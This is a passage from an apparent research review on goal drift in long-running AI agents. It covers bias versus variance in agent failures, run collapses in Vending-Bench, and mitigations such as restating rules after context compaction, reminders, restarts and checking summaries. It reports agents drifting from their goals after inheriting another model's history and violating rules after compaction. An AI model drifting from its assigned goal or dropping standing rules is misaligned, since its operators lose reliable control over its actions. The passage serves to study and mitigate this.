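where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. An agent that always passes half of its tests and always fails the others has an average error of 0.5, all of it bias. An agent that passes every test half the time has the same average error, but half of it is variance.

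The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer runs usually involve harder tasks, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same task, and those runs had similar scores. They conclude that capable AI systems working on complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

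This doesn't rule out goal drift. Hägele and colleagues looked mainly at final results, not at whether behaviour shifted during a run. Bias can also be substantial even when variance makes up a larger share of the error. And the agents that continued GPT-4o mini's history had a reason to err in the same direction, while agents in most of these tasks did not.

Averaging over many runs can also make sudden collapses look like gradual drift. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear link to the context filling up. If 2% of the working runs collapsed each day, 45% would have collapsed after 30 days. The average profit would decline smoothly, even though no single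 business had declined gradually.

To show drift, researchers need to measure the same behaviour at several points in many runs, look at individual runs as well as the average, and include control runs of the same length. If 10% of control runs and 30% of test runs end up off goal, about 60 runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Menon and colleagues used ten runs per setting for the investment test and five for the emergency room test, enough to detect only large effects.

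### Reminders, restarts and checks

The evidence best supports restating a rule right after compaction. When Chen restored the rules after every compaction, violations returned to zero, and each restoration added about 47 tokens. In a test with three models, putting the rules in the system message, which the software left intact, also prevented any increase in violations. Both tests covered only the next request that the rule prohibited, so they don't show how well models follow the rule over many hours.

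*ContextEcho* tested a reminder of about 78 tokens, telling the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and giving an example of a short answer. The reminder raised Sonnet 5's average rating on the three-point scale from 1.54 to 2.91. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure raised it to about 2, so any interruption had some effect. Giving the same instruction twice, once before the session and once just before the question, worked as well as the reminder.

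The reminder practically contained the answer to a question about favourite languages, so the high ratings mainly show that the model followed it. But the effect was still there about 100 messages later. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, reminders wore off quickly, but the software deleted each one after a single reply, whereas this reminder stayed in the context.

The reminder's effect on formatting didn't last as long. Sonnet 5 followed strict formatting instructions 82% of the time without the reminder, 95% just after it, and 85% about 100 messages later. Unrelated exchanges helped about as much as the reminder at first. Repeating a format or rule just before a step that depends on it therefore makes sense, especially if the step is irreversible, although these studies didn't test that case.

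The evidence for restarting from a clean context is only indirect. Menon and colleagues found that models which drifted after reading GPT-4o mini's history had stayed on goal with their own histories, which suggests that removing a bad history should help. In *CompAct-Bench*, an agent a quarter of the way through a programming task succeeded about as often with only the files (66.7%) as with the files and a summary (64.0%). At three quarters, adding the summary raised success from 71.9% to 86.1%.

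A restart is therefore most promising when the files contain most of the progress and the history shows signs of drift. It is riskier in research tasks, where the findings may exist only in the context. It also doesn't undo saved memories or past purchases, so the new run has to check those separately. None of these experiments compared restarting an agent that had drifted with letting it continue.

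A summary has to be checked against the original history because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes, the summary alone doesn't reveal its errors. The failures in *CompAct-Bench* and *Governance Decay* suggest checking that the summary keeps every standing rule, doesn't present guesses as facts, and lists the work already done. Only the effect of keeping the rules has direct experimental support. For memory, the results of Xiao and colleagues support correcting both the stored entry and any later question that relies on it, though only in small models.

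When one agent takes over from another, giving the new agent the goal and the files but not the full transcript might keep it from inheriting drift. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the context closely in such cases, but they tested neither approach.
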